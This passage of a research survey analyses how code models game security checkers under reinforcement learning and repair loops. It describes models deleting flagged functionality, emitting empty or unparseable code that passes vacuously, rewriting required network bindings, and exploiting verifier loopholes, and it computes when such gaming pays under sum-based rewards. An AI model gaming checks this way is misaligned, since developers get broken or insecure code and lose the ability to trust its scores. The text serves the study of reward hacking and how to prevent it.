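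Memorization alone doesn't explain why FALCON did better. All three policies had the same tasks and functional reward, and FALCON's fixed attack scripts should have been at least as easy to memorize as a detector's rules. Le and colleagues list that kind of specialization among the limitations of their method. A direct test would be to run REAL's detector on the trained policy's programs for the 164 test tasks. If the detector passed more and more of them while the security tests passed fewer, the policy would have learned to write insecure code that the detector misses. If the detector also passed fewer, the policy would have failed to generalize.

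SecCodePRM may also have been weak because much of the public data that Yu and colleagues drew on is C and C++ code, while the SecCodePLT tasks are in Python. A reward model that misjudges unfamiliar code is still a weak checker, but we could infer little from its failure about how well learned rewards could work on code like their training data.

The choice of oracle probably helps FALCON, because SecCodePLT+'s security tests attack the running program, as FALCON does. Both miss a flaw that no attack triggers, whereas a static analyzer might catch it and get no credit. Yao and colleagues' results have the opposite bias, because their oracle was the detector that had trained their policy. In each paper, the method that won was the one most like the oracle. The tests are still the better oracle, because a failed test means that an attack worked.

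Le and colleagues designed FALCON, so they had more reason to tune it well than to tune its rivals. They used the same hyperparameters for every reward, which is fair in one sense, but those settings may suit some rewards better than others, and REAL was originally trained with a different algorithm. The runs also cover only two small models, 3B and 7B, from one family. Stronger models might more easily find genuine fixes or the checker's blind spots, and these results can't show which effect would be larger.

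A joint score such as Func-Sec@1 doesn't show which kind of gaming occurred. It falls by the same amount whether a policy deletes the flagged feature, writes almost nothing or hides a working exploit from the detector. Telling these cases apart would require each program's functional and security results and an inspection of its code.

### The repair loop on CWEval

Le and colleagues also put four checkers in a five-round repair loop around a fixed model, GPT-5.4-mini, on CWEval. They compared the rise in each checker's own pass rate with the rise in Func-Sec@1, measured by CWEval's hidden tests.

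| Checker in the loop | Gain on the checker's own verdicts (points) | Gain in held-out Func-Sec@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language-model judge reading the source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attacker-written tests | +11.8 | −1.7 |

This comparison is cleaner than the one from training because both columns describe the same programs for the same tasks, so memorization can't explain a gap. However, the first column counts programs that the checker considers secure, while the second counts programs that are secure and also work. A program that becomes secure but still doesn't work therefore raises only the first count.

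Each CWEval task is worth 0.84 points, so the loss with attacker-written tests is only two tasks. Le and colleagues also report results by language and round, and adding them up across languages gives the number of tasks solved after each round.

| Checker in the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 73 | 97 | 100 | 103 | 103 |
| CodeQL | 73 | 77 | 78 | 81 | 81 |
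| Language-model judge | 72 | 72 | 70 | 75 | 72 |
| Attacker-written tests | 73 | 75 | 77 | 73 | 71 |

With attacker-written tests, the model first improved its programs and then made them worse. This resembles overoptimization, but the swing was only six tasks and could easily be noise. The attacking model has to work out the expected output for each attack itself. When it gets one wrong, the loop prompts the coding model to change a correct program, and each additional round is another chance for this to happen.

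With the language-model judge, the net change was zero because the model solved six more Python tasks in the last round than in the first, but four fewer C++ tasks and two fewer Go tasks. The judge's feedback evidently changed a lot of code. A developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would have seen a gain of 16 points.

CodeQL's gain was small but real. The number of solved tasks never fell between rounds and ended eight higher than it started. Four of the five languages improved, and C was unchanged. Unlike the other checkers, CodeQL slightly underestimated the held-out improvement. The gain was probably small because CodeQL misses about two thirds of insecure cases, and the loop doesn't change a program that raises no alert. Having few alerts leaves most flaws in place, but it also gives the model few reasons to break working code.

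FALCON's advantage in the repair loop may come partly from better feedback. When it finds a flaw, it gives the model the successful attack and a record of what the program did, which is easier to act on than a rule name and a line number. This feedback would help even if no checker could be gamed, so the repair loop results can't separate its effect from that of better resistance to gaming. The training runs can partly separate the two, because there the policy received only a number.

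### Coding runs in which hacking barely appeared

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried to produce reward hacking in code and mostly failed, as it reports in *Investigating reward hacking*. It built about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each paired with a verifier it could fool. One exploit simply added a particular string in a comment. In another, the submitted code altered the test inputs before the verifier used them to compute the expected answers. Each problem description contained a disguised hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

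The environment also included a "secure" verifier, meaning one that is hard to exploit, not one that tests whether code resists attack. The measure of hacking was the difference between the rewards from the exploitable verifier and the secure one.

The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs let the model try again after feedback. Hacking emerged very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told the model to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the two rewards grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward itself.

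These results count against the idea that training on a flawed verifier quickly teaches a model to cheat. They apply less directly to security checkers, because most of EleutherAI's exploits required a model to do something no ordinary programmer would do. A policy can hit a security checker's blind spots much more easily, because it can write an injectable query that happens to match none of the checker's rules.

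In EleutherAI's runs, some of the gap between the two rewards came from good-faith attempts that had bugs but passed because the exploitable verifier had too few tests. The team treated these as noise, and later versions of the dataset produce fewer of them. The equivalent for a security checker is a program written in good faith that has a security flaw but gets full reward. If training makes such programs more common, that is reward hacking, regardless of intent.

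Reward hacking also depends on the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate dropped below 5%. Le and colleagues trained only Qwen models, from the earlier 2.5 generation. If those models are similarly unlikely to use exploits unprompted, the results could understate how much other models would hack the reward.

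Many verifiers have flaws that models could exploit. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used language models to write wrong patches that pass a task's tests. With one attempt per task, the models found loopholes in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software repair problems, but in only 2 of 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1. Because these models were trying to cheat, the counts indicate how common loopholes are, not how often a policy would find them in ordinary training. The audit also cites earlier work in which policies did learn to hack in production coding environments. EleutherAI's difficulty may therefore be due as much to its models and hand-made exploits as to reinforcement learning on code in general.

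## Deleting the functionality that the checker flags

Deletion here means that a model removes behavior the task requires because that behavior triggers an alert. Removing the flagged line is the quickest way to clear an alert. In the item search, that line sends the database a query with the user's text pasted into it. A model could delete the line and return an empty list for every search, which would remove both the alert and the injection vulnerability but make the search useless.

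Removing flagged code is sometimes the right repair. For example, a double free is a memory error in which a program releases the same block of memory twice, and deleting the second release fixes it without removing anything the user needs. A static analyzer can't distinguish this deletion from the one in the item search because it analyzes only the code, not the task.

### Why deletion pays

A rule that looks for injectable queries stops matching when the query uses a placeholder or when the program has no query. The checker passes both programs, so only the functional tests can make their rewards differ. Suppose the item search has ten unit tests, and six still pass when the function always returns an empty list, because they check cases like unknown items and blank input. With the two-term reward and λ = 0.5, four possible programs score as follows.

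| Program | r_func | r_sec | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterized query | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Query deleted, empty list returned | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rewrite that crashes on every input | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Injectable query that the checker flags | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The real repair gets the highest reward, so a policy that can write it reliably gains nothing by deleting the functionality. If a policy rarely writes the repair, a group of eight programs might contain six flagged queries and two deletions. The deletions then get an advantage of +1.73 and the flagged queries −0.58, so the update makes deletion more common.

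In general, deletion scores higher than working but flagged code when

1 − f < λ / (1 − λ)

where f is the fraction of unit tests that still pass afterwards. At λ = 0.5 the right side is 1, so deletion wins unless the program fails every test. If function counts for 0.6 and security for 0.4, deletion wins whenever more than a third of the tests still pass.

Repairing flagged code is also often harder than deleting it. In the per-rule results from Lunghi and colleagues, the difficulty depends heavily on the kind of fix. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a hardened one is a mechanical substitution, but removing `eval` from a program that evaluates expressions means writing new code to evaluate them. When Steering passed the `eval` alert to the models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash solved 21 of 33 cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. Lunghi and colleagues found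 that the Qwen models often removed the flagged pattern and then failed to build a working program around its replacement. These models were not being trained and received no reward. But if a trainer scored the same programs, many failed repairs would earn the full security reward, just as deliberate deletions would.

### Four methods tested on the same programs

Dai and colleagues looked at what happens to working programs when a method tries to make them secure. Their results for PromSec with GPT-3.5-Turbo were one part of a comparison of four methods:

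- SVEN uses examples of vulnerable and safe code to train a prefix, a small set of added parameters that steers the unchanged model;
- SafeCoder fine-tunes the model itself on such examples, in the form of instructions and answers;
- CodeGuard+ skips training, steers the choice of each token towards secure code, and adds hints to the prompt, such as advice to use a safer function;
- PromSec is the repair loop that runs until Bandit raises no alerts.

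None of the four methods uses reinforcement learning. SVEN and SafeCoder train on fixed examples, not on a checker's score. CodeGuard+ doesn't optimize a score either, although the researchers chose its hints from the weaknesses that scanners had reported in the unmodified model's code. Only PromSec searches for a better verdict from a checker, so only its deletions can count as reward hacking. The other three delete functionality as a side effect of making code look safer.

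The researchers tested the methods on two sets of Python tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks with an average of 5.6 unit tests each. SecCodePLT+ has 1,201 tasks with an average of 7.5 tests each, which a language model wrote by running inputs through the reference solutions. They used seven models, mostly small and already old by 2025. Only PromSec could be used with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, because the other methods need access to a model's weights or to its choice of tokens.

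The researchers then checked what each method did to the programs that each model had got right without help. The table shows PromSec's results on BigCodeBench. "Clean" means none of the three analyzers raised an alert.

| Model | Working but flagged programs that became clean and broken (%) | Working and clean programs that stayed clean but broke (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.87 | 55.70 |
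| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 35.75 | 77.09 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 43.15 | 69.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.55 | 62.31 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.28 | 31.33 |
| GPT-4o | 8.10 | 16.74 |

The second column is surprising because these programs had no alert to remove, and PromSec is supposed to revise only code that Bandit flags. They can't have broken because of an attempt to clear an alert. The most likely cause is that the method had the model write the program again from a changed prompt. The two columns don't show that PromSec does more harm to clean programs than to flagged ones. The first column leaves out flagged programs that broke and kept their alerts, whereas nearly any broken version of a clean program is still clean, so it is counted in the second.

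*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026), in the version published at the software engineering conference ICSE, summarizes the damage by the worst case for each method. SVEN broke up to 76.74% of working programs, SafeCoder up to 84.05%, PromSec up to 77.09% and CodeGuard+ up to 80%. The figures for SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec come from programs that the checker had not flagged. The figure for CodeGuard+ comes from StarCoder-1B, which wrote so few working but flagged programs that 80% probably means four out of five. At the low end, CodeGuard+ turned only about 1% of Qwen2.5-Coder's working but flagged programs on BigCodeBench into clean, broken ones.

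To learn how programs lost their function, the researchers read every DeepSeek-Coder program on BigCodeBench that went from working with an alert to broken without one. They settled disagreements about the cause by majority vote. The published percentages correspond to these counts, out of 146 programs that worked but had an alert before any method was applied.

| Cause | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
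|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerable code | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| Nonsense, such as one word repeated | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Code unrelated to the task | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Still vulnerable, but the analyzers missed it | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other, such as a missing import | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 |

Removal accounts for 143 of the 183 cases. In one of them, CodeGuard+ left only the imports and a function that did nothing. PromSec, which measured success only by Bandit's results, removed the vulnerable code from about 40% of the 146 programs. SVEN, which had no checker in the loop, did so in about 36%. A model can evidently learn to make code look safe by leaving out the risky part even when it isn't optimizing for a score, which is a reason not to attribute PromSec's figure entirely to optimization. The inspection also covers only one model and one dataset.

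PromSec harmed GPT-4o's results less. It lowered the share of the model's BigCodeBench programs that passed all their tests from 60.4% to 46.2%, but the share that both worked and were clean fell only from 37.7% to 35.6%. Dai and colleagues found that this second drop was not statistically significant.

### Patches that remove the crashing feature

More recent evidence comes from vulnerability patching, where a model repairs an existing program. The models work as agents that can read and edit files and run commands. The checker is often a single input that used to crash the program, and a patch passes if the crash no longer happens. The agent can run that input any number of times, so the process resembles a repair loop. None of the studies below trained a model on the checker's result.

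*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original crash. The agents solved only 45.3% of the tasks, where a solution also had to prevent crashes on related inputs, give the same output as a reference repair on harmless inputs, and pass the project's unit tests. Even the three best agents, which stopped the original crash in over 97% of cases, solved fewer than 60% of the tasks.

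Deleted functionality accounts for some of the gap. In one task, nDPI, a library for identifying network traffic, crashed while copying metadata from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Buttercup, an automated patching system built by the security company Trail of Bits and running here on GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash by deleting the entire block that extracts the metadata. In a milder variant, agents kept the feature but added a check so broad that it rejected some valid inputs.

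The most common mistake was adding a local check next to the crash site, rather than deleting functionality. The check blocked the known input, but other inputs could still trigger the underlying flaw. This mistake accounted for 41 of the 81 patches by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol that passed the original test but failed the stricter ones.

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) gives a stronger reason not to expect deletion everywhere. Its security score is 1 if a patch stops the exploit and 0 otherwise. The score averaged 0.251 over 319 patches, so about 80 stopped the exploit. Of those, 79 were fully correct, so patches almost never stopped the exploit by breaking the program. The models usually failed to fix the flaw but mostly preserved what the program did, with an average functionality score of 0.832. The paper found no significant relationship between the security and functionality scores.

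*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) studies applications that act on a language model's output, for example by running database commands that the model writes. Between 11.3% and 24.8% of the failed repairs closed the security hole but broke ordinary use, while 27.1% to 44.4% left at least part of the hole open.

Several things could explain why these results differ from Dai and colleagues'. The patching agents are generally much stronger models, and they edit a working program instead of writing one from scratch. Tests also catch a deletion only if they use the deleted feature, so a low count can mean either that the agents rarely delete features or that the tests cover too few of them.

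### The network-binding alert

In the examples so far, the alerts were mostly right about the code, but the models responded badly. An alert can also be wrong for the task, in which case following it damages the program. Lunghi and colleagues found a clear case in the 84 Python tasks they took from BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications in several languages.

A server listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from anywhere that can reach the machine, while one listening on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, accepts them only from the machine itself. BaxBench runs every application in a container, an isolated environment with its own network, and both the functional tests and the attacks connect from outside, so its specification requires 0.0.0.0. The Semgrep rule `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host` flags this setting. The rule makes sense on a developer's laptop, where it could keep others on the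 same network from reaching an unfinished program.

Steering includes an instruction to put the task before the recommended fix. Even so, the models kept the required setting in only 4 of the 83 cases where the rule fired and the same model's unguided program had worked, and two of the three models never kept it.

The table shows what this did to the applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, averaged over three runs. FDSP is the repair loop based on Bandit's report.

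| Share of all applications (%) | No guidance | Steering | FDSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Semgrep | 34.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Exploited by at least one attack | 32.1 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| Working | 65.9 | 48.0 | 2.4 |
| Working and not exploited | 38.9 | 28.6 | 2.4 |

Steering cut the problem by about nine tenths as measured by Semgrep, and the share of applications exploited in attacks fell by a third. The drop in exploits came from applications that had stopped working, because BaxBench counts a server as not exploited if nobody outside the container can reach it. The applications that still worked were no safer, since attacks succeeded against 41% of them without guidance and 40% with Steering.

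In an extreme case of this, FDSP rewrote the listening address so consistently that no attack succeeded against the output of any of the three models, and the two Qwen models produced no working applications. A successful attack is the most direct evidence of insecurity that a checker can offer, but the absence of successful attacks here was not evidence of security without a functional test on the same program.

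DeepSeek-V4.1-flash did not always remove the functionality that was flagged. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that the program computes at runtime, which many tasks in RiskyPy, the benchmark built around analyzer alerts, require. The model kept the flagged requests in 53.4% of the 73 cases where the rule interrupted it. One plausible reason is that changing a listening address is a small edit that leaves the program looking complete, while a program that is supposed to fetch a page but never makes a request is obviously incomplete.

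The model's response also depends on how the alert is presented. Lunghi and colleagues tested a second method, Comment, which inserts a code comment that promises to avoid the issue and quotes the analyzer's message but recommends no fix. With Comment, Semgrep still flagged 35.3% of DeepSeek's BaxBench applications, and 68.3% of the applications worked, both close to the unguided figures. The model apparently kept the setting most of the time. Comment puts the alert in a different place than Steering does and also leaves out the recommendation, so we can't tell which difference made the model comply with Steering.

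### Obedience or gaming

Whether overcompliance counts as gaming is debatable. Steering puts the recommended fix at the end of the user's message, the part of the prompt closest to the code the model is writing. A model that changes the address because of this placement is misjudging which instruction takes priority.

Steering applies some pressure beyond the alert text, because each alert also rolls the program back. But a model can keep flagged code by writing it again after each rollback, because once the rollbacks run out or the rounds start to repeat, it finishes the program with the analyzer switched off. The surviving web requests show that this was possible. Obedience to the alert text therefore explains the lost bindings better than an attempt to get a clean verdict does.

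A developer who trusts the Semgrep figure is misled whether the model was following instructions or acting on a trained habit. The score improved, the code got worse, and repeated generation against Semgrep caused both, so the procedure as a whole meets the three conditions for reward hacking even if the model only did what it was told. If the model was following instructions, changing what it reads should help, as the results with Comment suggest, but a trained habit would need a change in the reward.

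The two-term reward would give 1 − λ to a server with the required binding, which passes its functional tests but gets flagged, and λ to an unreachable server, which fails every test but raises no alert. The two tie at λ = 0.5, and above that, training favors the broken server. Because the specification requires a binding that the rule flags, a program can earn the full reward only by writing the address in a form the rule doesn't recognize. That would be harmless here, since the alert is a false alarm, but a policy that learned the trick could use it to hide a real flaw.

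### Testing the feature that drew the alert

Any test that uses the deleted feature can detect the deletion, but ordinary test suites may not include such a test. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, calls a patch plausible if it compiles, stops the vulnerability and passes the program's tests, and warns that such a patch may still stop the vulnerability by removing a critical function.

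Shen and colleagues generate the missing tests automatically. Starting from the crashing input, they use a fuzzer, a tool that produces many varied inputs, to create others that follow the same path through the program before branching off. Those that don't crash the original program run the code a patch is most likely to change, and the patched program must produce the same output on them as a reference repair. Without this comparison, the share of solved tasks rose by 8.1 points on average, so the other checks alone would have accepted a fair number of bad patches. The researchers read the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that all were wrong. None was a plain deletion, so the evidence that the comparison catches deletions in particular is indirect.

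The method needs a reference repair. Training tasks often come with one, but a developer patching a new vulnerability has none and can only compare the patch with the vulnerable original. That comparison penalizes a correct patch for any behavior it deliberately changes.

The binding case also requires tests that connect from another machine. A server on the loopback address passes any test that connects from the same machine, and the fault appears only after deployment. Lunghi and colleagues warn that this kind of damage can go undetected in the loop for that reason.

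Even good tests can have too little weight in the reward to discourage deletion. If one unit test in ten covers the flagged feature, deleting the feature at λ = 0.5 lowers the test reward by 0.05 and raises the security reward by 0.5. A functional gate gives the security reward only if the code also does its job, so if the gate requires every test to pass, code without the feature gets no security reward. But if no test covers the feature, that code still passes the gate and gets the full reward.

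### Filtering and contesting alerts

Lunghi and colleagues conclude that alerts on behavior that the specification or the deployment requires should never reach the model, since telling the model to ignore them didn't work. Filtering looks practical because a developer could review the relevant rules by hand. Only 11 of the 225 rules in Semgrep's rule set ever interrupted Steering, and only six did so in ten or more cases for any one model. But the study tested no strategy that filters alerts, so the benefit of filtering is inferred from the damage that unfiltered alerts did.

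A filter on the checker's alerts would have to work task by task, because the same rule can be wrong for a container and right for a laptop. In reinforcement learning, the filter would also have to remove the alert from the reward, because hiding its text from the policy would not help if the required behavior still lowered the score.

The harder cases are alerts that are partly right. A task may require a program to fetch any address a user supplies, so an alert on the request seems to conflict with the task. But an attacker could use the same feature to reach servers inside a company's network. Filtering out the alert would protect the feature but also hide a real risk. The safe solution is to keep the request and check its destination, though the checker might well flag that version too.

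Lunghi and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting the model contest each alert. The model would either fix the problem or cite the specification to explain why the task needs the flagged behavior. DeepSeek's handling of web requests suggests that a capable model can sometimes make this judgment, but the binding results show that it can't do so reliably without being asked to justify itself.

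Letting a model contest alerts during training adds another risk. If a language model judges the objections, the policy could learn to write convincing objections to correct alerts. A narrower rule would accept an objection only if it points to a sentence in the specification that requires the flagged behavior. Under this rule, an objection defending the BaxBench binding would pass because the specification names the address, but an objection that the item search needs a pasted query would fail because nothing in the task asks for one.

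## Empty, trivial and non-compiling code that passes because nothing can be flagged

To delete a flagged function, a model must first have written one. A policy can skip that step and produce output that gives the checker nothing to examine, which also comes back clean. Such a verdict is a vacuous pass, and several kinds of output can earn one:

- an empty body, such as a file that holds only comments;
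- a stub, which has the right function name but does nothing or returns a constant;
- off-task code, which may run but has nothing to do with the request;
- code that does not parse because it breaks the grammar of its language;
- a refusal, in which the model answers in prose and writes no code.

An empty file has no vulnerabilities, so a checker that passes it hasn't missed a flaw. The pass becomes a problem when a developer counts it as evidence that the model writes secure code, or when training rewards the model for it.

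Dai and colleagues inspected DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's solutions to a task to create files that each contain a random number and then reset the cursor. The model's first version passed every unit test but built file paths from outside input without checking it, so an attacker could reach other directories. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the import lines and the function header, which pass any security check. CodeGuard+ only steers the choice of tokens and doesn't train the model, but a training run that rewarded clean verdicts would reward the same output.

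### Why nothing triggers an alert

Bandit runs its plugins over a program's syntax tree. If a bracket is missing, the parser fails and no plugin runs. A stub parses, but its tree contains no database call or `eval` for a plugin to match, and taint analysis usually finds no sink in it.

Compiled languages make the problem worse. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* points out that many analyzers need code that compiles completely. Coding tasks, however, often ask for a single function. An analyzer may return no result for a correct function without its surrounding program, and the developers must decide how to score it. If their reward treats "no alerts" as "secure", broken code and incomplete code both get full marks.

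Learned detectors and language-model judges work on text, so they can flag flaws in code that doesn't compile, but an empty file gives them nothing to flag. Security tests also pass a program that does nothing, because no attack against it succeeds.

### What an empty program earns

The table applies the two-term reward with λ = 0.5 and assumes that r_sec is 1 for code the checker can't examine.

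| Program | r_func | r_sec | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Flagged, passes every test | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flagged, passes 60% of the tests | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Secure, passes 60% of the tests | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 |

The empty program ties with one that does the whole job but draws an alert, and it beats a flagged program that does 60% of the job. In general, it beats flagged code when

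f < λ / (1 − λ)

where f is the fraction of tests that the flagged code passes. At λ = 0.5, this covers every flagged program that fails even one test. An empty program never beats a clean attempt, though. A clean program that fails every test also gets 0.5, and each test it passes adds to that. The temptation is therefore strongest for a policy that keeps drawing alerts whenever it tries.

Suppose that on a hard task a policy writes five flagged programs that pass 60% of the tests, two empty programs, and one secure program that passes 60%. The mean reward is 0.41. The secure program gets an advantage of +2.29, the empty ones +0.52 and the flagged ones −0.67. The update therefore favors the secure program most, but it also makes empty programs more common. If the policy had written a sixth flagged program instead of the secure one, the empty programs would have had the highest advantage,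 at +1.73 each.

Yao and colleagues' REAL gives a reward of −1 to code that doesn't run, so code that doesn't parse gets the lowest possible reward. But an empty function runs without error. REAL averages its two rewards, so by its formula a function that runs, passes no tests and triggers no detector rule gets 0.5.

The penalty may even encourage such stubs. Suppose a policy's real attempts either succeed completely and earn 1 or crash and earn −1. A real attempt has a higher expected reward than a stub, which earns 0.5, only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. If crashing code also earned 0.5, a real attempt would never earn less than a stub. REAL's trained 7B policy passed the unit tests on about three quarters of its test tasks, so it evidently didn't resort to stubs, but a weaker model on harder tasks might.

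### Training on the detector alone

In early reinforcement learning runs on PurpleLLaMA, a set of security-related coding prompts, Yao and colleagues rewarded only the detector's verdict. The model learned to write empty programs or comments, which did nothing but scored perfectly, so the researchers added the unit-test reward.

They later repeated the detector-only training as an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The table shows the percentage of the 164 SecCodePLT+ test tasks that each model passed.

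| Model | Unit tests, before training | Unit tests, after | Detector, before | Detector, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 7.3 | 36.0 | 92.7 |
| 3B | 28.0 | 15.9 | 33.5 | 90.2 |
| 7B | 29.9 | 34.1 | 39.0 | 83.5 |

The 0.5B policy passed the detector on nearly every task, while its already poor functional results fell by almost half. About 85% of its programs were clean but did not work. The pattern also appeared when Yao and colleagues replaced the security detector with a type checker on another dataset. The 0.5B policy reached 99.8% on the checker, while the share of its programs that passed the tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%.

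The 7B policy did not collapse, even though it got no reward for working code. It passed slightly more unit tests than before, and the share of its programs that passed both checks rose from 11.0% to 28.7%, less than half of the 61.6% it reached with both rewards. A larger model can probably write a safe version of most programs about as easily as an empty one, so it has less to gain from writing empty ones. The published scores don't separate empty programs from real attempts that failed, so the 85% is only an upper limit on vacuous passes at 0.5B. Yao and colleagues kept the rest of the training pipeline unchanged, which presumably includes the −1 penalty for code that doesn't run. If so, most of the broken programs did run.

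### Broken code that counts as clean

Repair loops can produce many unflagged but broken programs even without any training. Lunghi and colleagues ran FDSP, a loop in which a model proposes several fixes for each analyzer report, on the 73 tasks of RiskyPy. With Semgrep in place of Bandit and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the model, the loop cut the share of flagged programs from 74.0% to 1.4%, or one program. Only 46.6% of the programs were unflagged and worked, while 52.0% were unflagged and broken.

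Subtracting the published shares gives the same breakdown for all three models. Every figure is a percentage of all programs.

| Model | Flagged, no guidance | Flagged, FDSP | Working and unflagged, FDSP | Broken and unflagged, no guidance | Broken and unflagged, FDSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 74.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 | 8.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 74.9 | 9.6 | 48.9 | 5.9 | 41.5 |
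| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 90.0 | 19.2 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 22.4 |

For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, about 60% of the drop in flags came from programs that no longer worked. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash it was about a third.

Most of these broken programs must at least parse, because Lunghi and colleagues made FDSP discard any candidate fix that doesn't. Otherwise, the analyzer would report nothing on a fix with a missing bracket, and the loop would treat it as a success, ranking it above a real repair that left one alert. The step doesn't remove stubs or full programs with bugs. Lunghi and colleagues didn't sort the broken programs by cause, so the 52.0% includes both vacuous passes and failed repairs that left plenty of code to examine.

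PromSec did far worse with the same model. Only 1.4% of its programs worked, again a single program, while Semgrep's flag rate fell to 39.7%, so nearly 59% of the programs were broken but unflagged. PromSec tries to minimize the number of distinct CWEs that Bandit reports, and Bandit reports none for a program that doesn't parse. Lunghi and colleagues return the best-scoring round and mention no filter for such programs in PromSec, so they could have returned an unparseable draft. They also had to train PromSec's graph network themselves because the original release doesn't include a trained one, which may have contributed to the poor result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, however, the same version kept 77.6% of programs working and removed no flags.

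The language-model judge used as the security oracle rated 68.5% of PromSec's programs safe, compared with 47.9% of the unguided ones. The judge was instructed to call a program secure if it contained no vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task, so a program that can't run counts as secure. Lunghi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the share of programs that both work and are secure as their main measure. PromSec lowered that share from 31.5% to 1.4%.

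### The SecureCodeRL pilot

Sijwali and Saha's SecureCodeRL pilot, published in January 2026, used competitive programming problems, in which a program reads input and must print exactly the right output. Before any reinforcement learning, they tested three existing models on these problems.

| Model | Clean (%) | Parses (%) | Passes all tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 99.7 | 20.2 | 1.3 |
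| CodeLlama-7B | 99.5 | 48.9 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 96.3 | 83.4 | 14.3 |

The three models rank in opposite orders on parsing and on security. StarCoder2-7B looks the safest, but four fifths of its programs aren't valid Python. The security score covers all outputs, including those that Bandit can't parse and therefore can't flag. Nobody had optimized these models against Bandit, so the ranking isn't a result of gaming.

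Sijwali and Saha then fine-tuned a 1.3B model on example solutions and trained it further with PPO, in three variants. They tested each model on 20 held-out problems.

| Model | Parses (%) | Passes at least one test (%) | Clean under Bandit (%) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 45 | 0 | 100 | 0.40 |
| PPO-simple | 15 | 0 | 100 | 0.40 |
| PPO-fresh | 25 | 0 | 100 | 0.40 |
| PPO-continue | 60 | 5 | 100 | 0.41 |

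The 5% is one problem out of 20. Security has a weight of 0.4 in the reward, so the mean reward is almost exactly what a program gets for having no alerts. PPO-simple and the fine-tuned model had the same mean reward, although 17 of PPO-simple's 20 programs could not be parsed, compared with 11 of the fine-tuned model's.

Competitive programming rarely calls for risky code, so even the programs that parsed provide little evidence about security. Sijwali and Saha also counted suspicious text patterns, a rough measure that works on code that doesn't parse. That count rose for PPO-continue while Bandit found nothing. They attribute the rise to longer and more varied programs triggering simple patterns, and they treat the count as a debugging tool.

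SecureCodeRL's main idea is a functional reward with partial credit. If almost no program passes a test, a reward based on test results is zero nearly everywhere and the policy learns nothing. About a quarter of the failures in its benchmark were programs that printed nothing, often because the code computed the answer but didn't print it. A plain test score gives such a near miss the same zero as a syntax error, so SecureCodeRL gives credit for each stage. The last column gives the total reward when Bandit finds nothing.

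| What the program does | Functional reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 | 0.40 |
| Parses but crashes | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Runs but prints nothing | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Prints something but passes no test | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Passes half the tests | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Passes every test | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Partial credit gives a struggling policy a signal to learn from, but it also raises the reward for a trivial program. A file with one print statement earns 0.76 without attempting the task, while a fully correct program whose Bandit findings reduced its security score to zero would earn only 0.60. The pilot showed no sign that a policy learned to submit only a print statement, although with 20 problems per model it could hardly have detected this.

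The mean rewards in the pilot don't fit this scale. If 45% of the fine-tuned model's programs parse, the mean should be at least 0.45, but the reported mean is 0.40. The evaluation probably used the plain share of tests passed instead. The pilot also had no comparison run with an all-or-nothing functional reward, so it can't show that partial credit caused the one success.

### Multiplying the terms and gating the security reward

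An empty program profits from the two-term reward because the reward is a sum. SAFE@k avoids this by multiplying, and a training reward can do the same:

r = r_func · r_sec

Another option is a functional gate. A strict gate includes the security term only when every test passes, while a proportional gate multiplies the security term by the fraction of tests passed. The table shows the example recomputed under all four rules, with λ = 0.5.

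| Program | Sum | Product | Strict gate | Proportional gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
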